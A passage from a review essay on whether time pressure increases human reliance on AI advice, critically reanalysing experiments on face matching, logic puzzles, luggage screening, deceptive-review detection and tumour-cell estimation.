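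This calculation is most useful for AI-first experiments, where participants give no answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so e has to be measured in people working alone. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) applies the same logic in a more elaborate form, modeling how people decide without help and then using that model to predict their decisions with AI assistance in a diabetes prediction task. The simple formula assumes that wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, which could fail if a surprising recommendation makes a person re-examine the case.

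### What a study needs

To show that time pressure strengthens the influence of AI advice, a study needs an unaided group under the same time limit, enough cases where the AI is wrong, a test of whether the time limit changes the effect of the advice, and honest information about the AI's accuracy.

The unaided group provides e. In a person-first experiment, people's own first answers can serve much the same purpose if the time limit also applies to them, although people may put less effort into these answers if they know advice is coming. Unaided answers also show whether there is anything for people to correct. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the people's answers, so a deadline could hardly reduce how much people corrected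 the AI in such a task.

Counting the errors that wrong advice adds can understate its influence under a time limit, because hurried people have fewer right answers left to overturn. In the 20-case example, wrong advice adds 8 errors without a limit and 6 with one, although the switch rate is one half in both conditions. The advice also multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 6 without a limit and by 3.5 with one, so the odds ratio, a common measure for yes-or-no outcomes, has the same problem. The switch rate under the limit would have to exceed two thirds before the advice added more errors than it does without one. Researchers who want to measure the pull of the advice should therefore test the change in s, or in the switch rate, directly.

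Even a constant switch rate can mislead, because a deadline changes which cases people initially get right. Suppose that 12 of the 16 cases in the example are easy and people get the other 4 right only when they have time. Without a limit, they switch on 5 of the easy cases and 3 of the hard ones, or 8 out of 16. With a limit, they initially get only the 12 easy cases right, and they switch on 6 of them. The switch rate is 50% in both conditions, but comparing the same 12 cases shows that switches rose from 5 to 6, so the advice has become slightly more persuasive.

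A study should also check whether the time limit changes responses to right and wrong advice differently. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) made this comparison for explanations of AI advice, not time limits. Explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on people's willingness to follow the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

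People can also follow the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 10 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 6. If the person follows it on exactly those 6, they get all 10 right, but if they follow it on 6 chosen at random, they get about 5 right. Guo and colleagues call the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases discrimination loss. When they reanalysed an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, they found that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but lost far more by following it on the wrong questions. Time pressure could increase discrimination loss without changing the switch rate.

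The number of AI errors limits what any of these tests can detect. People in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The data are consistent with a rate anywhere from roughly 32% to 44% with explanations, so the result does not establish that explanations were harmless. In the 20-case example, an experimenter would need about 350 judgments of wrong advice in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 70%. That requires roughly 180 people per condition if each sees two AI errors, as in Hua and colleagues' time conditions. If each sees 20 errors, it requires about 18 people, though the true number is higher because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Detecting a difference of the same size between the deadline's effects on the aided and unaided groups takes about four times as many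 judgments in total.

Experimenters can most easily get more errors to study by showing people a less accurate AI. Von Felten and colleagues selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each of their screening tools, even though the tools were right on 82% and 73% of test cases. But people may treat a tool that fails half the time differently from one that rarely fails. Whatever accuracy experimenters choose, they should tell participants the true figure for the cases they will see. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment were given an overstated figure, so it is hard to tell whether they trusted the AI too much or simply believed the experimenters.

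Honest information also lets researchers judge people by their strategy as well as by the outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that following an AI is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong. By that standard, people whose skill drops under time pressure may be right to follow the AI more often.

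## Experiments where the AI's answer is shown first

Researchers were studying how time pressure affects the use of automated aids about a decade before Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict students' results. One concern at the time was underreliance. People often overruled a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, and time pressure seemed like a possible way to reduce this.

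### Early research on automated aids

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes evidence from Rice and Keller (2009) that time pressure can improve performance with a highly reliable aid. Operators who had enough time tended to ignore the aid and performed worse than it did, while those under time pressure tended to comply and performed as well as the aid or better. The title of a 2008 conference paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, suggests the same connection.

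Whether time pressure helps depends on how reliable the aid is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People in a hurry depended more on the aid. Their performance improved if the aid was highly reliable and got worse if it was not. This would fit with haste making people follow advice whether it is right or wrong. Tunstall and Rice later found that haste helped less when targets were easy to find, probably because people need little help with those.

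These results concern overall performance, so they do not show how many of the aid's errors people caught. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) also does not show this. In its experiment on planning missile strikes, sixteen people, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match missiles to missions. They could ask the software for a plan, which obeyed the fixed rules but was usually not the best available. In the high-pressure version, a message after three and a half minutes reversed the missions' priorities and left 90 seconds to plan again. This doubled the odds of a participant using the software more often (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), but overall performance did not change significantly.

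Participants in this experiment saw the software's answer only if they asked for it. The new orders gave them a second plan to make as well as less time, and they may have asked for help because of the extra work. Several told Boussemart and colleagues afterwards that they should have used the software once the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly, so time pressure can evidently also stop people from using an aid.

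Tatasciore and Loft (2024) come closer to measuring correction in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. They gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) add, in their summary of this experiment in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, that people also detected fewer of the automation's errors.

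Time pressure does not always make people rely more on an aid. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either 5 or 10 seconds for each. In half the trials, a red or green signal showed an aid's verdict before the image appeared. Participants then inspected the greyed-out image by moving a small window over it, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they uncovered. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, but time pressure did not detectably strengthen the aid's influence on any measure.

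Participants reported threats more readily with the aid than without it, and they uncovered less of the empty bags before clearing them. Neither effect was reliably larger with 5 seconds than with 10. How readily they reported threats is a better test of dependence here than accuracy. The aid gave eight false alarms for every threat it missed, so people who relied on it more should have reported more threats. Following it more often would hardly have changed their accuracy, because they were right on 88.3% of bags without it and it was right on 85%.

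Rieger and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from Rice's. The earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Participants in the luggage experiment also had little to gain from an aid that performed slightly worse than they did.

### Predicting students' results in 10 to 25 seconds

Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants predicted whether students had passed or failed a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and parents' jobs. The AI was a simple statistical model trained on the same kind of records.

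Participants first practised by making predictions about 15 students. After each prediction, they saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases for which this was true. In the 36 test cases that followed, however, only 21 of the predictions shown (58.3%) were right.

The accuracy was so low partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions. They picked cases of medium difficulty, hoping that participants would know enough to notice the errors but would not lose faith in the AI. Each participant worked through four blocks of nine cases, with a limit of 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case in random order. Every block contained two reversed predictions.

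The task had only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a reversed prediction gave the right answer, and the experiment could measure correction directly. Participants corrected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. A linear fit estimates that the correction rate rose by 1 percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8), or 15 points over the 15-second range (1.5 to 27).

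The range is wide because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. There were 94 answers per limit, so the rise from 48% to 67% is a rise from about 45 right answers to about 63. Collins notes that this is the only statistical test the paper reports for the pattern, and that it barely reaches significance. The researchers did not preregister the analysis or explain why they chose it, and other reasonable analyses might have given a different result. They also did not publish the data, so nobody else can check whether they would.

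On the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time at every time limit. Collins finds this figure unbelievably low and suspects a mistake in the chart. If it is correct, one encouraging result is that extra time did not make people reject more of the AI's ordinary predictions.

It also suggests that they missed most of the AI's genuine errors. The predictions on the screen were wrong in 15 cases. The researchers had planted eight of these errors, and the model had made the other seven itself. Someone who disagreed with 10% of the 28 ordinary predictions disagreed with about three, so they could have corrected at most about three of the seven genuine errors, and only if they never overruled a correct prediction.

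Planted errors were easier to catch, perhaps because the model had originally got those cases right. The facts about the student therefore probably pointed to the right answer, and a careful reader could see that the recommendation did not fit. When a model makes its own mistake, the facts often point to the wrong answer, as with a diligent student who fails. A person with the same facts may be misled too, however long they look. The gain from extra time in this experiment therefore applies to errors that the available evidence can expose, and real AI errors may be harder to catch.

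No participants made the same predictions without the AI under each time limit, so it is also unclear whether extra time reduced the AI's influence or just improved people's own judgment of the students.

Participants could not move on early, so someone in the 25-second block who chose an answer after 8 seconds had another 17 seconds to change it. Rastogi and colleagues therefore tested what happens when people have to spend longer on a case. People who are merely allowed to spend longer might move on as soon as they have an answer. When asked how often they had used all the time available, 15 participants said frequently, 24 occasionally, six rarely and two never.

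### Logic puzzles with and without timers

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, included an unaided group, which the student experiment lacked. Their online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for choosing one of five medicines. In one puzzle, the alien's brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins were also acceptable but treated fewer of the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5, and any other 0.

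The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a reason, such as "low blood pressure", that participants could check against the rules. Some participants saw the recommendation from the start, some saw it only after giving a first answer, and others worked without the AI. A mixed group switched at random between these three arrangements.

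Participants under time pressure saw two clocks. One showed the time left in the shift, and the other counted down 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, though participants could carry on after that. In the person-first design, another countdown of 20 seconds began when the recommendation appeared. The other participants had equally long shifts but saw no clocks.

Overreliance here is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that participants accepted. This measure differs from the one in the student experiment in two ways. First, there were five medicines to choose from, so participants could reject a bad recommendation and still not choose the best one. Second, half of the AI's bad recommendations were for treatments that worked but were inferior, so accepting one was a less serious mistake than letting an impostor through a passport gate.

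In the first experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, with the timers alternately on and off. Overreliance in the AI-first group was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). In the person-first group, it was 0.37 without timers and 0.42 with them.

A flaw in the experiment may have hidden a larger effect. Participants who began without timers took their time at first, but after a shift with timers, they kept working quickly even when the timers were removed. The results for shifts without timers therefore included many people who had already learned to hurry.

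A similar habit appeared in *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), a follow-up to Rice and Keller's experiment with 72 students and an aid that was right 95% of the time. Students who had to hurry in the first session kept complying with the aid in the second, even when they had more time to overrule it. They had learned that complying worked, which was true with such a reliable aid. But the participants who played doctors to aliens also kept up their pace, even though their AI gave the best answer only 60% of the time. Giving people more time may therefore do little if they learned the task under time pressure.

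In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned each of 316 new participants to work one 20-minute shift either with or without timers. The table gives the averages, with standard errors in brackets to show how far each average is likely to be off by chance.

| | Accuracy, no timers | Accuracy, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers | Seconds per puzzle, timers |
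|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 (0.06) | 0.51 (0.03) | – | – | 86 (12) | 44 (4) |
| AI-first | 0.77 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.01) | 0.41 (0.04) | 0.59 (0.04) | 76 (6) | 41 (2) |
| Person-first | 0.79 (0.02) | 0.76 (0.02) | 0.36 (0.04) | 0.44 (0.05) | 79 (5) | 55 (3) |
| Mixed | 0.73 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.02) | 0.50 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.05) | 76 (5) | 54 (5) |

Overreliance in the AI-first group rose by 0.18, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). In the person-first group it rose by only 0.08. It is tempting to conclude that answering first protects people from the effects of haste, but the numbers do not establish this. The difference between the two rises is 0.10, and its standard error is

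√(0.04² + 0.04² + 0.04² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.085

That gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.27, so timers may have increased overreliance much more in the AI-first group than in the person-first group, or slightly less. The researchers found that AI-first participants were more overreliant than person-first participants while the timers were running (p = 0.04). This is a reason to prefer person-first advice under time pressure, but it does not show that time pressure affects the two groups differently.

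The timers lowered accuracy by 0.15 among people without the AI and by 0.03 in the AI-first group. The AI probably reduced the effect of time pressure, but this is not certain, because the unaided groups were only about half as large and the 95% interval for the difference between the two drops runs from about −0.02 to 0.26. The evidence that the AI helped people under time pressure is much clearer, since they scored 0.74 with AI-first advice and 0.51 without any.

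These figures also make the extra reliance look more reasonable. Without timers, people working alone scored 0.66, slightly below the AI's 0.70. With timers they scored 0.51, so the AI's lead grew from 4 points to 19. We therefore cannot tell from the rise in overreliance whether participants relied on the AI more than they should have.

It is also unclear how many corrections the timers prevented. Out of 100 puzzles, about 40 came with a wrong or inferior recommendation, and the timers led people in the AI-first group to accept about seven more of these. If people would otherwise have given the best answer on all seven, accuracy would have fallen by between 3.6 and 7.2 points, depending on how many of the recommendations were wrong rather than merely inferior. It fell by 3 points. Some people who accepted bad advice might have chosen a bad medicine anyway, or gains on puzzles where the AI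 was right might have offset the losses. Given the standard errors, the timers could also have prevented all seven corrections.

People also got through more puzzles with timers, which average accuracy per puzzle does not show. At the average speeds in the table, an AI-first participant would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers and 29 with them. With timers, they would score roughly 22 points instead of 12, but would also accept about seven bad recommendations instead of three. That might be an improvement for someone sorting invoices, but a hospital would not usually accept four more mistreated patients in return for a shorter queue.

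The mixed group was an exception, as its overreliance fell from 0.50 to 0.44 under time pressure, though this change could be due to chance. Without timers, people in this group relied more on AI-first advice than people who saw such advice on every puzzle. Earlier researchers had also found this and called it a scarcity effect, in which people rely more on help they see less often. The effect did not appear with timers. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised reliance so far that scarcity added nothing.

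The researchers also used the mixed group to explore whether some people benefit more from answering first. They split participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half. On hard puzzles with timers running, the more overreliant half scored 55% with AI-first advice and 70% with person-first advice, although person-first advice took them longer. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to their accuracy. The less overreliant half scored about the same with either order and worked faster when they saw the advice first.

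The improvement from 55% to 70% is large, but it comes from little data. The more overreliant half probably had about 23 people, and each would have seen about four hard puzzles with each kind of advice. The researchers also sorted people into halves using answers from the same 20 minutes. Someone who happened to accept several bad AI-first recommendations was more likely to end up in the overreliant half, which could exaggerate the gap. A new experiment would need to identify overreliant people before testing both kinds of advice on them.

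This may be feasible because overreliance was fairly stable. People who accepted more bad recommendations in the first 10 minutes also tended to accept more in the second 10. Under time pressure, only the half of participants who overrelied less in the first 10 minutes later scored higher than both the AI and the unaided group (complementary performance). An average rise in overreliance can therefore hide large differences between people.

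### Studies that found no change in decisions

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make soldiers rely more on an AI. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators and decide whether to attack a group of enemies, given the risks to civilians, allied troops and infrastructure. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds and worked with or without an AI recommendation. The recommendation appeared after they reviewed the scenario but before they gave any answer.

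Participants attacked in 95.8% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 1.8% of those where it was clearly wrong and about 60% of morally difficult ones. The researchers report no effect of time pressure or the AI on the rate of attack.

The attack rate is weak evidence against greater reliance because it does not measure agreement with the AI. If an AI recommends attacking in some cases and holding back in others, people could follow it much more often without attacking more often overall. In the clear scenarios, participants nearly always made the expected choice, so the AI also had little room to influence them. Salatino and colleagues do not report how often participants agreed with the AI or how often they followed it when it was wrong.

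Participants did feel less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4. The researchers take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that haste may lead to overreliance. But people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having followed any advice, and time pressure lowered the rating by only about 2.5 points on a 200-point scale.

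A small student project, Voorter's *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), measured agreement directly and also found no effect of time pressure. Its 71 participants, nearly all young students, played a game in which they decided whether to trust another player. Before each choice, they saw advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from another participant. They followed it about equally often with and without a timer, whichever label it carried. However, the timed rounds always came second, after participants had practised the game and formed a view of the advice. The timer may also have put little pressure on them, since each choice was simply "in" or "out".

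## Experiments where the person answers before seeing the AI

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can set separate limits on the time for inspecting a case and the time for reconsidering it after the advice. Shortening the first period has a different effect from shortening the second.

### Faces shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds

Hua and colleagues limited only how long participants could view the faces. The 129 participants, all US residents, judged 78 pairs of faces, 26 at each viewing time. After each pair disappeared, they answered "same" or "different" and said whether they were guessing, probably right or definitely right. They then saw the software's answer next to their own and gave a final answer. The faces did not reappear, so participants who disagreed with the software had to rely on memory.

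The researchers truthfully told participants that the software would be right on 92.3% of pairs. A real face recognition system had got all 78 pairs right, and the researchers reversed its answer on six of them, two at each viewing time. They chose pairs that the system had nearly got wrong. These planted errors are probably more realistic than the ones in the student experiment, where Rastogi and colleagues picked errors they hoped people would notice.

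| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers that were right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Pairs on which people changed their answer | 17.73% | 16.96% | 14.79% |

(Hua and colleagues give the final accuracy and the average of first and final accuracy at each viewing time. The top row follows from these by subtraction.)

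Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that the software would help most when people had the least time to look, and it did. Accuracy rose by 14.8 points after a 2-second view and by 12.2 points after a 10-second view, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). People also changed their answers more often after 2 or 5 seconds than after 10.

The team had already run a preregistered experiment with a different set of faces, the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2. The effects were in the expected direction but not significant, despite a large sample. Hua and colleagues think participants did so well on their own that the software could do little to help, so they switched to harder faces. That explanation is sensible, since people who are nearly always right rarely disagree with accurate software. Still, only one of the two experiments produced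 a positive result, and the effect may be small or absent when the task is easy.

### More disagreements or more deference

Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure increased reliance on the software, but also note that participants disagreed with it more often after a short view. Their published averages are enough to estimate how much of the rise in switching was due to these extra disagreements.

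A person and the software disagree when exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent,

share of pairs with a disagreement = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a

where p is the person's accuracy before the advice and a is the software's accuracy. After a 2-second view, this is 0.628 × 0.077 + 0.372 × 0.923, or about 39% of pairs. After a 10-second view it is about 35%. Practically every change of answer was towards the software, so dividing the changes by the disagreements gives the switch rate. It was about 45% after 2 seconds (17.73 ÷ 39.2) and 42% after 10 seconds (14.79 ÷ 35.1).

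If the switch rate had stayed at 42%, the extra disagreements alone would have raised the changes from 14.8% of pairs to 16.5%, which accounts for 1.7 points of the 2.9-point rise. The other 1.2 points come from people switching slightly more often when they disagreed. With about 1,200 to 1,300 disagreements at each viewing time, a three-point difference in the switch rate could easily be due to chance.

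People's errors and the system's were not quite independent, because the pairs that were hard for the real system were also hard for people. On the six pairs with wrong advice, participants changed from right to wrong in 138 of 774 judgments. Hua and colleagues report that accuracy on these pairs fell by 31% to 45% of its starting level, depending on the viewing time. The first answers must therefore have been right only about 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If first answers were equally accurate at both viewing times, the switch rates become 49% and 47%. If 40% were right after 2 seconds and 50% after 10, the rates become 50% and 46%. On these assumptions, extra disagreements explain between half and three quarters of the rise.

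A steady switch rate also explains why the software helped most after the shortest view. When the software was right, participants who had started with the wrong answer switched to its answer about half the time, so only about half of the additional mistakes caused by a short view remained in the final answers. In the table, first answers are 4.8 points worse after 2 seconds than after 10, but final answers are only 2.2 points worse. This can happen even if people are no more deferential after a short view. When the software is wrong, its answer cannot correct a mistaken first answer, so a steady switch rate offers no protection against the additional mistakes.

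### Confidence was the main guide to switching

People need some way of deciding which disagreements to concede. Participants in the face matching experiment mostly seem to have used their own confidence.

| Confidence in first answer | First answers that were right | Changed answer when the software was right | Changed answer when the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57.1% | 30% | 33% |
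| Probably | 63.2% | 16% | 15.4% |
| Definitely | 73.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

When participants disagreed with the software, they changed their answers roughly 49% of the time if it was right and 40% if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly. As a share of all pairs, participants changed their answers about as often whether the software was right or wrong, at each level of confidence. That share includes pairs where the participant and the software agreed and there was no reason to switch. Participants disagreed with the software on about a third of pairs when it was right and about 45% when it was wrong.

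Confidence made a far bigger difference. When the software was right and they disagreed with it, participants who had guessed switched to its answer roughly 70% of the time, compared with about 25% for those who had answered "definitely". These figures assume that first answers on these pairs were about as accurate as others given with the same confidence. The confidence results were similar at all three viewing times. If a short view hardly changes how sure people feel, and they switch when unsure, the switch rate should hardly change either.

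Switching when unsure is reasonable, because participants' confident answers were right more often. But even their "definitely" answers were right only 74% of the time, which is odds of about 2.8 to 1, compared with 12 to 1 for the software. Without other information, the unbiased person in Rastogi and colleagues' formula would have followed the software even after answering "definitely". Participants kept a wrong answer about 1,550 times when the software was right, and kept a right answer about 210 times when it was wrong. Collins criticizes this as "insufficient anchoring". Final accuracy stayed more than 12 points below the software's at every viewing time, although participants knew how accurate the software was.

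### Did a shorter view reduce correction?

Hua and colleagues also predicted that participants would accept more of the software's errors after a short view. They tested this by comparing how many points accuracy fell when the advice was wrong. The drop did not differ significantly between viewing times (p = 0.29).

A fall in accuracy measured in percentage points can understate how much advice sways hurried people. The researchers also give the fall as a percentage of the accuracy before the advice, which is very nearly the share of right first answers that wrong advice overturned. That share was about 44% after a 2-second view, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds, so participants may have resisted wrong advice better after the 10-second view.

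The experiment is too small to settle whether longer viewing helps. At each viewing time, people made 258 judgments after wrong advice, and about 115 of these began with a right answer, so the gap between 44% and 31% is about 15 answers. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 26 points, and even that is too narrow because it ignores that all the answers concern the same six pairs of faces. It is also odd that 5 seconds was no better than 2. Hua and colleagues cite several studies in which people with no time limit took 5 or 6 seconds to match a pair, so the 5-second view was close to a normal pace. If the gain is real, it came from looking for longer than people usually choose to.

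Participants gave fewer right answers on the pairs with wrong advice when they had less time to look (p < 0.001). But that comparison averages their first and final answers, so it includes the loss of skill under time pressure as well as any effect of the advice. The logic puzzle results are also inconclusive, because the rise in overreliance among people who answered first was small enough to be due to chance.

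### Luggage and medical images

As in the face matching experiment, an aid reduced the harm from time pressure in a visual search task. Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people working alone worse at telling whether a target was there, but had no such effect on people with the aid. This held in two experiments, one that varied time pressure from trial to trial and one that varied it between blocks. Even so, people with the aid always did worse than the aid would have done alone.

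Mouse movements again showed how much of the image participants had searched. They searched less under time pressure and when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey take this as a sign that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. Hua and colleagues go further and cite it as evidence that people relied on the aid more under time pressure. But people in a hurry will search less with or without an aid. The results would show that haste increased reliance only if the aid reduced searching by more when time was short.

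The same two researchers had earlier run two luggage-screening experiments to test whether the timing of the advice matters. Participants looked for threats in X-ray images for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure lowered performance with and without an aid. When it came after the inspection but before the final decision, time pressure lowered performance only among people working alone.

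Hua and colleagues describe the work as finding that time pressure harmed unaided screening but not aided screening, which is correct only when the advice came after the inspection, not before it. Neither experiment found the improvement in overall performance under time pressure that Rice and Keller had reported for a highly reliable aid. People with an aid again mostly did worse than the aid alone.

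The researchers concluded that an aid can reduce the harm from time pressure only if people assess the image before they see its advice. Their evidence is that the effect was significant in one experiment and not in another, which does not establish that the effects differ. Their visual search study also fits this conclusion poorly. Participants searched less when they had the aid, which suggests they could see its advice while searching, yet the aid still reduced the harm.

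The luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, in which the advice came first, fits the rule. Its figures also weaken the researchers' suggestion that participants had little to gain from the aid. On a standard measure of how well someone tells bags with weapons from bags without them, the aid scored 2.59, participants with 10 seconds scored 2.81, and those with 5 seconds scored 1.96. The 5-second group could have gained something from the aid, but showed no sign of depending on it more.

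These luggage and medical results all measure overall performance, and do not show that people who inspected first caught more of the aid's errors. If advice makes up for a hurried inspection, it does so mainly when the aid is right.

### More time to reconsider

An operator might also have plenty of time to look at a case but very little to think about the AI's answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two periods separately. Participants worked on spatial reasoning problems and estimated counts, with one time limit for giving a first answer and another for weighing the AI's suggestion before giving a final one.

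The effect of the time people had before their first answer depended on the task. The time they had after seeing the advice had a clearer effect. People with longer to decide were more likely to follow the AI, which may be surprising, because if haste keeps people close to the AI's answer, extra time should have made them follow it less.

Anchoring can explain this if the anchor is the person's own first answer. In an AI-first design, people may start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it, whereas people who have already answered start from their own answer and adjust towards the AI's. Suppose a person estimates 40, the AI suggests 60, and each step of adjustment leaves 80% of the remaining distance, as in the earlier example based on Lieder and colleagues' model. The person reaches about 50 after three steps and about 58 after ten. The extra time raises the weight of advice from 0.49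 to 0.89. Cao and colleagues also found that participants tended to keep their first answers, which fits this account.

People might instead have used the extra time to check the AI's answer. Someone who doubts the AI's solution to a spatial problem can work through the problem again, and if the AI is usually right, they will usually end up agreeing with it. They might also have spent the time looking at the suggestion itself. Cao and Huang, in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, tracked participants' eyes during a spatial reasoning task and found that spending a larger share of time looking at the AI's suggestion was associated with more agreement. This is only a correlation, and people may look longer at a suggestion they already mean to accept.

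If people use the time to check the AI's suggestions, they should accept more right ones and fewer wrong ones. If they drift towards the AI or become used to its answer, they should accept more of both. An overall increase in following the AI is compatible with either pattern, so it doesn't show that time to reconsider makes people worse at catching errors. But it does count against the summary in *From 911 to Hospital*, the paper on emergency medical services, according to which enough time after the AI's input reduces blind adherence.

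It also matters whether people can still see the evidence while they reconsider. An operator with the traveller still in the booth can recheck the ears or the jaw after the software answers, whereas Hua and colleagues' participants could only reweigh what they remembered.

### A clock that people beat by ten seconds

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, put a time limit on the whole decision. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer. Each person judged 24 reviews. On eight of them, a right answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds, and an on-screen timer counted down past zero into negative numbers. On another eight, the bonus had no time limit. The last eight also had no time limit, but a wrong answer cost 80 cents.

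The AI was wrong on half the reviews, and the researchers did not tell participants how accurate it was. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another also saw the words that had counted for or against that answer highlighted, and a third read a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

The time limit did the most harm in the group with written explanations, where it lowered both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance (p < 0.01 for each). Under the time limit, these participants were less likely to accept correct advice when their first answer was wrong, and more likely to give in to wrong advice when it was right. Both measures also fell in the group with highlighted words, though less clearly.

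Haduong and Smith suggest that stress made people rely more on the AI. Greater reliance would explain why people gave up more right answers, but it should also have led them to accept more good advice, and they accepted less. Together, these changes mean that people became worse at telling good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues would count as discrimination loss. The switch rate alone might not have shown this at all, because giving up more right answers raises the rate and accepting less good advice lowers it.

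The result needs replication. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations under the time limit, and since people get about 55% of such reviews right, the AI would have contradicted only about two correct initial answers per participant. The researchers also tested many combinations of pressure and explanation without correcting the p-values for multiple comparisons. In their statistical model of all three groups, pressure was associated with lower relative self-reliance but had no clear effect on relative AI reliance.

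The timing data are perhaps more useful. Participants spent an average of 30 seconds on each review when there was no time limit and 20 seconds when the limit was 30. The limit was about as long as they normally took, but they hurried and left a third of it unused. One participant wrote that in the timed reviews they "just went with" the AI's decision. Extending the limit to 40 seconds might not help someone like this much. It might be more effective to remove the countdown from the screen, though Haduong and Smith did not test this.

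The threat of losing money slowed participants down. They spent 40% longer on their first answer than in the condition with only a bonus, and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People are barely better than chance at spotting deceptive reviews, so there may have been little more for them to find with extra time.

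## Pathologists estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

Most participants in experiments on AI advice and time pressure have been students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. Rosbach and colleagues instead asked pathology experts to do a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue.

Laboratories use this estimate when they test a tumour for mutations, which helps doctors choose a treatment. If too much of the DNA in a sample comes from normal cells, the test can miss a mutation. Overestimating the share of tumour cells can cause a false negative, and underestimating it can lead to an unnecessary second biopsy, as *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* explains. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Smits, Kummer and colleagues (2014), in *The estimation of tumor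 cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists*, found that pathologists wrongly judged samples to contain enough tumour cells in 27 of 72 observations. This threshold matters less for more sensitive tests. *A Challenging Correlation between Tumor Cellularity and Somatic Variant Allele Fraction* describes a laboratory that tests every sample, whatever its tumour cell percentage.

The estimate is hard to make by eye because it depends on the number of tumour cells, not the area they cover. Tumour cells can be much larger than the immune cells around them, so a few can fill a large part of the image. Sherrie Rice reports that 28% of 57 laboratories were using area instead. Counting every cell would be more accurate but would take too long for routine work, so pathologists usually make a quick estimate by eye.

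### One experiment in three papers

The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two pathology residents and one other member of pathology staff. They judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

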